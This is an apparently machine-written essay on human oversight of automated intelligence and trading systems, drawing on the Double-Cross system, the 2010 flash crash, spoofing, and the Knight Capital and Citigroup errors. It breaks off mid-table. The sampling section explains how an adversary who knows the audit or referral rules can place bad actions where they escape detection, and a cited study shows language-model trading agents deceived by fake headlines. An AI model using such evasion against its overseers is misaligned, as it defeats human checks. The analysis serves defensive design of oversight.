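# Human oversight when intelligence collection and deception are both automated

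## Collection, deception and what human oversight means

Intelligence work is the gathering and assessment of information about other parties to inform decisions. It begins with collection, which means obtaining information that its holder wants to keep from the collector, or gathering open material such as news reports and commercial satellite images. A collector may recruit a person with access, intercept communications or break into computers. Analysis then turns this material into a judgement about what is true and what is likely to happen. Counterintelligence is the detecting, blocking, misleading or exploiting of another party's collection. One of its methods is deception, which military commanders also use. Deception aims to make an opponent believe something false and act on that belief.

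Software now does part of this work on both sides. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, describes how security services can use face and pattern recognition to pick likely spies out of surveillance data without human intervention, and how informants can use language models to invent plausible secrets. The article is mostly about what intelligence officers ought to do and makes few claims about current operations. This limitation is common because agencies keep their working systems secret, so outsiders have to reason from neighbouring fields.

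A pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. The pipelines discussed here run from collecting information to acting on it. A pipeline works at machine speed when consequences build up before a person can notice, decide and act. Some steps may be carried out by an AI agent, a program built on a language model that pursues a task by using software tools. The sketch below shows the two opposing pipelines in simplified form. It is generic, and no agency has published it as its design.

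| Collecting side | Defending side |
|---|---|
| Choose targets and questions | Choose what to protect and where to watch |
| Search, intercept or break in | Record activity and look for signs of an intruder |
| Sort, translate and summarise the take | Judge whether a sign is an intrusion and, if so, whose (attribution) |
| Draw conclusions and report them | Block the intruder, watch it, or feed it false material |
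| Act on the report and set new questions | Study the intruder's reaction and adjust |

The collection and deception chains feed each other. A break-in leaves traces that the defender's detection software picks up. The defender may respond with a decoy, which is a false file, credential, account or machine meant to mislead or expose an intruder. Once the intruder copies a false file, that file enters the collection chain and is sorted and summarized. The official who reads the summary may have no way of seeing the original. The collector's next move gives the defender a hint of whether the decoy worked.

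### The Double-Cross system

People ran a contest like this by hand during the Second World War. MI5, Britain's security service, caught German spies and made them report to Germany under British control. Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* counts 120 such agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, hence "double cross") supervised what they sent. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, wrote the official report in 1945. The published version, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), records 226 weekly meetings, the last in May 1945.

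The committee existed because a double agent has to tell the truth most of the time. An agent who sends only lies, or nothing of value, soon loses the enemy's trust, and the enemy then won't believe the one big lie that justifies the whole effort. So somebody had to decide which true facts Germany could have. MI5 could not do this alone. As Masterman points out, it could hardly expect to go on running agents if it gave away the exact location of an aircraft factory that the enemy might bomb the following week. The armed services and the civil departments therefore supplied officials who could approve or refuse messages, and the system's first principle was that none went out without written approval.

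Answering a German question took several steps. If Germany asked about the aerodrome at Northolt, the agent or a stand-in would go and look, as furtively as a real spy, so that the report contained what a real spy could have seen. An MI5 case officer then drafted the message, and the Air Ministry struck out whatever it judged too valuable, sometimes three-quarters of the text. The case officer replaced the cuts with invented material, which also needed approval.

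Approval also involved checking that the agents' lies were consistent. Germany might suspect two agents if they contradicted each other on a fact it could easily check, or if their reports were too alike. The committee compared the messages of all the agents, and MI5 kept detailed records of everything each had claimed. The file on the agent Garbo ran to some fifty volumes. Masterman thought a case officer should handle at most two major cases at once, and ideally only one.

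Britain could also see whether Germany believed the stories, because its codebreakers were reading German messages. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, calls this a "closed loop" in which the British sent out false information through the agents, read decrypted German messages, and changed the stories that had failed to convince. The greatest of these deceptions persuaded Germany that the main landing of June 1944 would come near Calais rather than in Normandy. According to Andrew, MI5 told Churchill four weeks after the landings that Germany had held back divisions from Normandy because it still feared an attack at Calais.

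One decision went above the committee. In the summer of 1944, German flying bombs aimed at London tended to fall two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The deception planners wanted the agents to exaggerate the hits in the north and west of the city and keep quiet about those in the south and east, so that Germany would shorten its aim further and more bombs would miss the most crowded districts. The Chiefs of Staff agreed, but the Cabinet refused because it was unwilling to take responsibility for where the bombs fell. The planners got a grudging directive only in mid-August, after some two months of attacks. The delay did harm, and Masterman plainly resented it. But the Cabinet was deciding who should bear the danger, and checking the messages for secrecy or consistency would not have raised that question.

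Much of what made this supervision possible has no obvious counterpart in an automated contest. The committee could delay decisions, because a wireless agent could get one message through and then fake a breakdown while MI5 finished its enquiries, and the silence did little harm. A defender who waits while software is copying files loses the files. The committee also had decrypts that showed what the enemy believed, independently of the agents' reports. A modern defender can watch what an intruder does inside the defender's own network, but will seldom see what the intruder's masters conclude. Finally, few people could enter or leave Britain after the fall of France in 1940, so Germany had hardly any other spies there to contradict the controlled ones. Masterman warned that such luck would not come again.

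It is unclear how much the careful checking contributed, because Germany was so easy to deceive. MI5 once had an agent make deliberate, glaring blunders to teach Germany what a controlled agent looked like, but Germany kept trusting him. Masterman concluded that the British had been too cautious. Software that can compare every report with every other might well catch such blunders.

### Where a person can stand in a pipeline

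*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. To meet the definition, a person must both monitor the system and be able to intervene.

Discussions of automation often describe a person's role by its place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene while it runs. These labels fit single steps better than whole systems. For example, a pipeline might need a person's approval to enter a network but then sort the stolen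 files with nobody watching.

The review point, a place in a pipeline where a person examines something and can change what happens next, is a more useful unit of analysis. The six kinds of review point differ most in what happens when the reviewer is unavailable or overloaded.

| Review point | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule review | Approves targets, limits and thresholds before the system runs | The system does not start, or keeps its old rules |
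| Approval gate | Says yes to a step that waits for the answer | The step does not happen |
| Exception referral | Decides a case after the system meets a named condition, stops and calls | The case waits |
| Sample audit | Examines a selected part of the system's actions | Every action stands |
| Release review | Examines a product, update or report before it leaves the pipeline | The product stays inside |
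| After-the-fact inquiry | Reconstructs what the system did once it has finished or stopped | The cause stays unknown and the fault can recur |

An automatic pause is a halt triggered by a preset limit, with no human decision at that moment. It gives people time to review but is not itself a human review. It still depends on people, who set the limit beforehand and usually decide whether to restart.

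Most of the six appear in the Double-Cross system. In a rule review in September 1941, the board above the Twenty Committee agreed in principle that agents could stage acts of sabotage without its approval each time, provided one named official consented. Every outgoing message went through a release review that was also an approval gate. After the war, the Allies conducted an after-the-fact inquiry by searching German intelligence records for anything they had missed. Masterman's account includes no sample audits of the traffic, which would have had little purpose because officials were already reading every message.

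Gaube and colleagues add that oversight usually needs several layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs. Systemic overseers study the system's behaviour over many cases and redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce law and contract, as courts and inspectors do with state surveillance. Approval gates, exception referrals and release reviews belong to the real-time layer, where machine speed causes the most difficulty. The other three mainly affect the next run, so they can proceed at a human pace.

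### Four tests of a review

A review point on a diagram may still be worthless. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons and, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recounts, has since become a general principle for AI. The adjective is there to exclude people who are in charge only on paper. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give it more exact content. On their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

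- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course and follow it through, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Their examples include a factory robot and a tool that ranks university applicants, where nobody is trying to fool the overseer. In an intelligence contest, however, an opponent directly manipulates what the overseer knows. Adapting the conditions to that setting gives four tests of a review.

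The first thing human reviewers lose at machine speed is time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists enough time to respond as a separate requirement, alongside enough information and a workable means of stopping. Reviewers need time to read the case, check other sources and decide. They also need to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's attention would wander.

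The second test is whether the reviewer has evidence that came from neither the reviewed system nor the adversary. In Mulligan's thought experiment, a country makes some number of telephone calls worth intercepting each day, and its counterintelligence service adds ten times as many indistinguishable fakes. A call drawn at random then has a one in eleven chance of being genuine, about 9%, and an analyst can't improve on that by listening to more calls or listening more carefully. A human source who knows which conversations took place could identify the genuine calls without listening to any of them. Germany failed this test throughout the war, when it checked the reports of one British-controlled agent against those of another. General suspicion is no substitute for such evidence. Andrew relates that in 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that its best British spies, the Cambridge Five, were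 too good to be true and must be part of a deception. They were genuine, and Moscow accepted this only a few months before the Normandy landings.

Reviewers need competence as well as evidence. MI5 knew its agents better than anyone but was not qualified to judge how much a detail about an aircraft was worth to the enemy, so the Air Ministry made that decision. Reviewers also need to understand the remedy as well as the fault. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) therefore requires an interface to provide information about whether to intervene, how to do so, and the likely effects.

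Last, the reviewer must have the power to change the result before the harm is irreversible. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a subtler case, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way of providing essential services afterwards, so nobody will press even a working button. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Overseers may sense this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

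All four tests assume that the overseer has fitting intentions, which is not always true. Masterman observed that the German officers who should have doubted their agents had recruited those agents themselves. The officers' standing, and presumably their income, depended on the agents, so they defended them against every criticism from Berlin.

When a person must approve individual actions at machine speed, the review often cannot pass all four tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that effective control does not require manual approval of every action, since limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of that control. This argument is fair but incomplete. A rule review can take days or weeks, so it easily passes the time test, but the reviewer must approve limits before the adversary has moved, based on a guess about what the adversary will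 do. Even with time and good evidence, people often approve what a machine shows them without enough scrutiny, as the errors at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 illustrate.

### The arithmetic of delay, staffing and sampling

Three short calculations give a first idea of whether a proposed review can work. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real system.

The first concerns delay:

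harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If a system performs 10,000 actions an hour and one in a hundred does damage, it takes 100 harmful actions an hour. If staff need twenty minutes to notice, ten to decide and five to act, the system will take about 58 harmful actions before they stop it. Halving the time to decide prevents only about eight of these, while an automatic pause after thirty seconds limits the total to about one. In a contest, an intruder works hardest to lengthen the time staff need to notice.

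The formula assumes a steady rate, which is optimistic. If an intruder's foothold doubles every five minutes, the same thirty-five minutes contain seven doublings, and one compromised machine becomes 128. The formula also doesn't suit harms that a single action completes. Nobody can take back a secret once an intruder has copied it, so only a review before the copying can pass the fourth test.

Staffing follows from a second product:

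reviewers needed = actions per hour × hours per review

Reviewing 10,000 actions an hour at thirty seconds each would require about 83 people working at any moment. Covering every hour of the week with people who work forty hours would require about 350, before allowing for holidays, sickness or busy periods. Thirty seconds is also very little time if the reviewer has to find independent evidence. At ten minutes per action, nearly 1,700 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

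With exception referral, seventeen people can give each case its ten minutes if the system refers one action in a hundred. This helps only if the harmful actions are among those referred, and an adversary who learns what triggers a referral can stay just short of it. An adversary can also use harmless oddities to trigger ten times as many referrals, which leaves the same seventeen people one minute for each case.

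The third calculation concerns sample audits. If auditors pick each action with probability p, independently and at random, and there are k bad actions, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has committed 20 bad actions, auditors who check a random 1% of its actions have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of catching at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to check about 14% of all actions, which would take twelve people working continuously at thirty seconds per action. If they kept checking only 1%, they would not reach 95% until the system had committed about 300 bad actions. These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad action they check. If they recognise only half, the 18% falls to under 10%.

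They also assume that the adversary cannot tell which actions the auditors will pick. Suppose the audit covers only every hundredth action, transfers above a certain size, or actions during office hours. An adversary who knows the rule can put all 20 bad actions among the unaudited 99%, which cuts the chance of detection from 18% to zero, however skilled the auditors are. Partial knowledge also helps, because each bad action moved to a time when audits are less likely lowers the chance of detection. Even against a random audit, an adversary can concentrate the damage in one large action, which a 1% sample will miss 99 times in 100. Auditors therefore do better to draw the sample after the actions have happened, from a log that the audited system cannot alter, and to check the actions that could do the most damage more often.

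MI5's case officers once believed they were under an unpredictable audit of this kind. For years they assumed that Germany had other spies in Britain whom they didn't know about and whose reports might expose any false message, so they took precautions with every message. No such spies existed, and Masterman later wrote that the British could have deceived more boldly had they realised this from the start.

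## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading pauses

Financial markets provide the best public record of automated systems reacting to one another at machine speed. The systems compete, and some deceive the others. Exchanges log every order, so investigators can reconstruct events to a fraction of a second. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about twenty minutes, with no news to explain it. The standard account of this "flash crash" is a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

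### What happened on 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By early afternoon, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

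The company used a program that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took twenty minutes. Choosing the program's settings was in effect a rule review, and adding a price limit at that point would have taken little effort.

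The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. They soon resold what they had bought, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. A simplified formula shows the feedback:

next minute's volume = other trading + k × 0.09 × this minute's volume

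Here k is the number of times a contract sold by the program changes hands within the minute. If k is 5, total volume settles at about 1.8 times the volume of other trading. If k is above 11, volume grows every minute until the program finishes or the buyers run out. The true value of k is unknown, but the joint report describes the kind of repeated trading that k counts, which it calls "hot-potato" trading. In fourteen seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

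The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account's E-mini trades in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, and found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

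At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its software does this when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, would move the price too far. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied and began to rise, even though the selling program ran for another six minutes. Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out what is happening, so if the pause worked, it was because people had set the rule beforehand.

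Whether the pause caused the recovery is less certain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the same index arrived later and later from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not make sense of the data and returned once they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

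A second crisis began in individual stocks as the E-mini recovered. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market while they did this. Some traded by hand but could cover only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to about $40 within four minutes.

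Each firm's pause was prudent on its own, but together the pauses removed the buyers the market needed. The human review that followed did work. As people checked their data and resumed trading, most prices returned to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level.

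There are other explanations of the crash. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and said that its credit checks, order-size limits and price bands had worked as designed. That may well be true, but such limits have a weakness, because a program can do harm through many orders that are each acceptable. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* stresses the breakdown of arbitrage, in which traders buy in one market and sell in another, normally keeping prices aligned. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash. This evidence is suggestive and fits the regulators' account of a large sale hitting a market with few buyers.

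### Deceiving the other side's algorithms

Spoofing is placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. It exploits the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell. A large block of sell orders suggests that many people want to sell, so programs and people who read the book may lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the false orders.

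Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London, did this for years. His U.S. Department of Justice *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes his methods. One program typically placed five large sell orders at different prices slightly above the best price on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Another program handled false orders at or near the best price. Whenever someone joined the queue behind one of these orders, the program added one contract to it, which sent it to the back of the queue. Sarao admitted that he meant the orders to create a false impression of supply and demand, and he gained at least $12.9 million from them.

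Sarao deceived "other market participants", according to the plea agreement, which doesn't specify how many were programs. Given the volume that high-frequency traders handled, many must have been. Sarao's own explanation supports this, since he said from the time of his arrest that he had been trying to throw off high-frequency traders who were making money from his trades (Fortune, 2016). On that account, he saw the false orders as counterintelligence, a way to feed false signals to the programs monitoring him.

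How much Sarao contributed to the flash crash is still disputed. The case against him rests on the size of his sell orders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts them at $170 million to over $200 million on the day of the crash, or 20–29% of all sell orders in the order book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which regulators consider one of the causes of the crash.

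But the program's orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. Market-data analyst Eric Hunsader told NPR's Zarroli that Sarao had brought the kindling for a forest fire that still needed gasoline and a match. Aldrich and colleagues went further, calling it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They found almost no relationship between sell orders far from the best price and later price movements, though they could not rule out that some algorithms reacted to such orders. Their argument is the stronger one on causation, because the guilty plea is good evidence of what Sarao did but little evidence of what would have happened without him.

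The case also shows how slow an inquiry after the fact can be. The CFTC brought its complaint in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and says that Sarao was still trying to manipulate the market that month. Investigators had excellent evidence. When they asked Sarao in 2014 about the moving orders, he replied that he "rarely" placed them, but the records showed nearly 20,000. A counterintelligence service has no such complete record of what its opponent did. Sarao spent four months in jail and, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), received a year of home detention after helping the government identify other market cheats.

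Traders built on language models also read the news, so a deceiver can reach them with text alone. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three recent models an unsourced headline saying that a company was under investigation for its accounts. Two models sold in every case and the third in 77% of cases, and they nearly always sold the entire holding. Wang and Saxena also tested a real hoax from 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. When the text named Barack Obama, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of decisions and often identified the hoax. When the text said "the President" instead, it sold in 96%. The model had apparently remembered the old hoax rather than judged whether the report was credible, which would not help it recognize a new one.

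### The controls that followed

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual stocks. Trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A more refined rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, later replaced these pauses. It blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also tightened the older market-wide halts, which the flash crash had not triggered.

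| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down, for large US shares | Price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% either side of its recent average | Five-minute pause in that share |
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15-minute pause in all shares |
| US market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Trading ends for the day |
| Check before an order leaves a broker | Order exceeds a credit or size limit, or looks like a mistake | The order never reaches the exchange |

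An SEC rule of November 2010 made the last control compulsory. The control is aimed mainly at errors inside a single firm, such as Knight Capital's in 2012, and would probably not have stopped the E-mini sale, which was deliberate and made up of ordinary orders.

The main worry about halts is that they may hasten the fall they are meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so they must bear the risk of bad news until trading resumes. As a halt becomes more likely, they become less willing to hold shares, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. E-mini data from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model. Prices swung more and trading increased as the market neared a halt (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

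In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt triggered by a 5% fall. The halt was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The threshold was tight for such a volatile market, so the episode is stronger evidence against bad settings than against halts in general.

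There is also evidence against a magnet effect. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading and price swings slowed as prices neared the limit, whether or not the limit was public. The findings may differ because Clapham studied volatility interruptions, typically short pauses in single securities, which investors have less reason to fear than a halt that locks them out of the whole market. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues from theory that halts triggered by the size of price swings, rather than by a set price, would weaken the magnet effect.

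South Korea has used its halts often in 2026. Its exchange stops trading for twenty minutes when an index falls 8%, and before that it can apply "sidecars", temporary curbs on program trading. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a halt on 28 July, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another the next day, the eighth of the year. On 15 October, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers on KOSPI, KOSDAQ* (2026), both main markets fell far enough for a halt even though the exchange had already curbed program trading. These falls followed bad news about inflation, interest rates and the returns on AI spending. A pause can't change such news, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without one.

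Wang and Saxena tested several controls by releasing the fake headline into a simulated market of software agents that traded as the three language models had. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time because all of them tried to sell within four minutes. The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 runs. Two controls on the agents prevented the crashes when used together. One froze an agent's new orders after a sudden price drop without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other stopped an agent from trading once its losses passed 3%.

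The results depended heavily on how agents stopped. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with an automatic sale at the same 3% threshold, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents over their own thresholds. These results come from a simple model of one thinly traded share, in which ordinary buyers always remained. In 2010 many of the firms that paused were the buyers, and stopping a program is safe only if nobody urgently needs what it was doing.

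### From flash crash to flash war

A "flash war" would be an escalation between automated military systems that happens too fast for the people in charge of them to keep up. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* introduces the idea with two Amazon booksellers who used automatic pricing for the same textbook on fly genetics. One seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached over $23 million.

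The essay then describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose cyber defences automatically hack back. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's software traces the intrusion and attacks A's computers, A's software retaliates, and the exchange spreads to new networks. According to the essay, hacking back was not US policy at the time of publication.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes circuit breakers for the battlefield. Treaties would define a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon and AI system that advises commanders would pause or scale back its attacks, giving leaders time to think. The article admits that an aggressor might stay below the threshold or take advantage of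 the pause, but argues that a local defeat is better than a wider war.

The proposal relies on features of markets that armies and intelligence services lack, most importantly an operator who can stop everyone. The CME could halt E-mini trading because every trade took place on its own machines, but it could halt only its own market, and individual shares crashed just afterwards. A battlefield has no such operator, as the Center's article concedes. Defense One describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both stopped, but whichever stops first is exposed to the other.

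Markets also have a shared record of events. Exchanges timestamp each order using GPS time signals, so investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events to the millisecond. Rival intelligence services can use equally accurate clocks, but they have no shared log. A defender's record of an intrusion starts only when its software detects it, perhaps months after the break-in. The two sides would therefore find it very hard to agree on who had escalated first or whether both had stopped.

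Finally, an intelligence service cannot recover a secret it has lost, whereas an exchange can cancel trades, although in 2010 exchanges cancelled only the most extreme ones.

Espionage is also harder to pause automatically, because a good spy leaves no visible change for a shared measure to register, whereas everyone in a market can see the price. The Center's proposal would keep intelligence and surveillance systems running through a pause so that commanders can see what is going on, which means it might slow a battle but would not interrupt collection.

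Each side can limit its own systems without a treaty, shared clock or trust. A loop between two systems continues only while both keep responding, so a limit on one can stop it. If the second bookseller's program had refused to charge more than $200, the first seller's price would have stopped at about $254, even if the first seller had not known about the limit or agreed to it. A country could likewise cap the number of outside computers its defences may act against in an hour, or confine automatic responses to its own network. Wang and Saxena's simulation supports putting such limits outside the AI model, where a deceived model cannot override them.

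When one side reaches its limit and pauses, the other may continue to attack. An adversary that discovers the limit could also trigger it on purpose. The trading firms that paused in 2010 stopped buying altogether, and a defence that paused in the same way would leave its network open. A better design would suspend attacks on outside computers but keep blocking intruders on its own network. Staff could then use the time to check who is responsible, since the computer that appears to be attacking may be a hospital server that the intruder has taken over.

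## Human checks that failed: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

An automatic limit gives people time, but they still have to notice the problem and choose the right remedy. In two well-documented trading errors, staff were at their desks and software was sending them warnings, yet Knight Capital lost $460 million and Citigroup lost $48 million. Neither error involved an adversary, so an intelligence service would face the same weaknesses in human review even if its opponent did nothing to exploit them.

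### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes what went wrong.

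The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and on the eighth the setting still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

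The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, while Knight could still have fixed the fault without losing any money. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions eventually cost it over $460 million, so the average cost of delay was

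$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second.

Knight's losses varied from minute to minute, and the firm did not know its final loss until it had closed the positions. But the average loss per minute gives a fair idea of what a ten-minute meeting would have cost.

At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, which would exceed such a limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind in heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come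 from.

The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The SEC does not explain their reasoning, but undoing the latest change is a common response when a fault appears on the day of a release. Here it made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers too and began to process orders. Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without knowing the cause, but Knight had no guidance on when to do that.

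Knight's slower reviews had also failed. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the SEC's 2010 rule on checking orders before they leave a broker, but had never considered that the router might malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule required, which mistakenly stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and none of the nine noticed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

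### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup error began with a trader at the bank's London securities business. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the business a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning of the error almost minute by minute.

In 2022, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

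The trader did check the order, but looked at only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 concerned "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned "soft" blocks, which a trader can override. One of the soft warnings was supposed to flag any basket worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the list. A second pop-up showed the value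 of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The monitoring teams did not stop the order either. The desk that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, the covering team phoned other desks and searched the news for a cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

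The trader found the error in a separate risk system, opened at 09:07 while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's side of the deal. The system should have shown a holding of just over $1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, nearly fourteen minutes after selling had begun. Noticing the problem took about ten of those minutes, and finding the cause and cancelling took the other three and a half.

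| Check | Who or what made it | Value of orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
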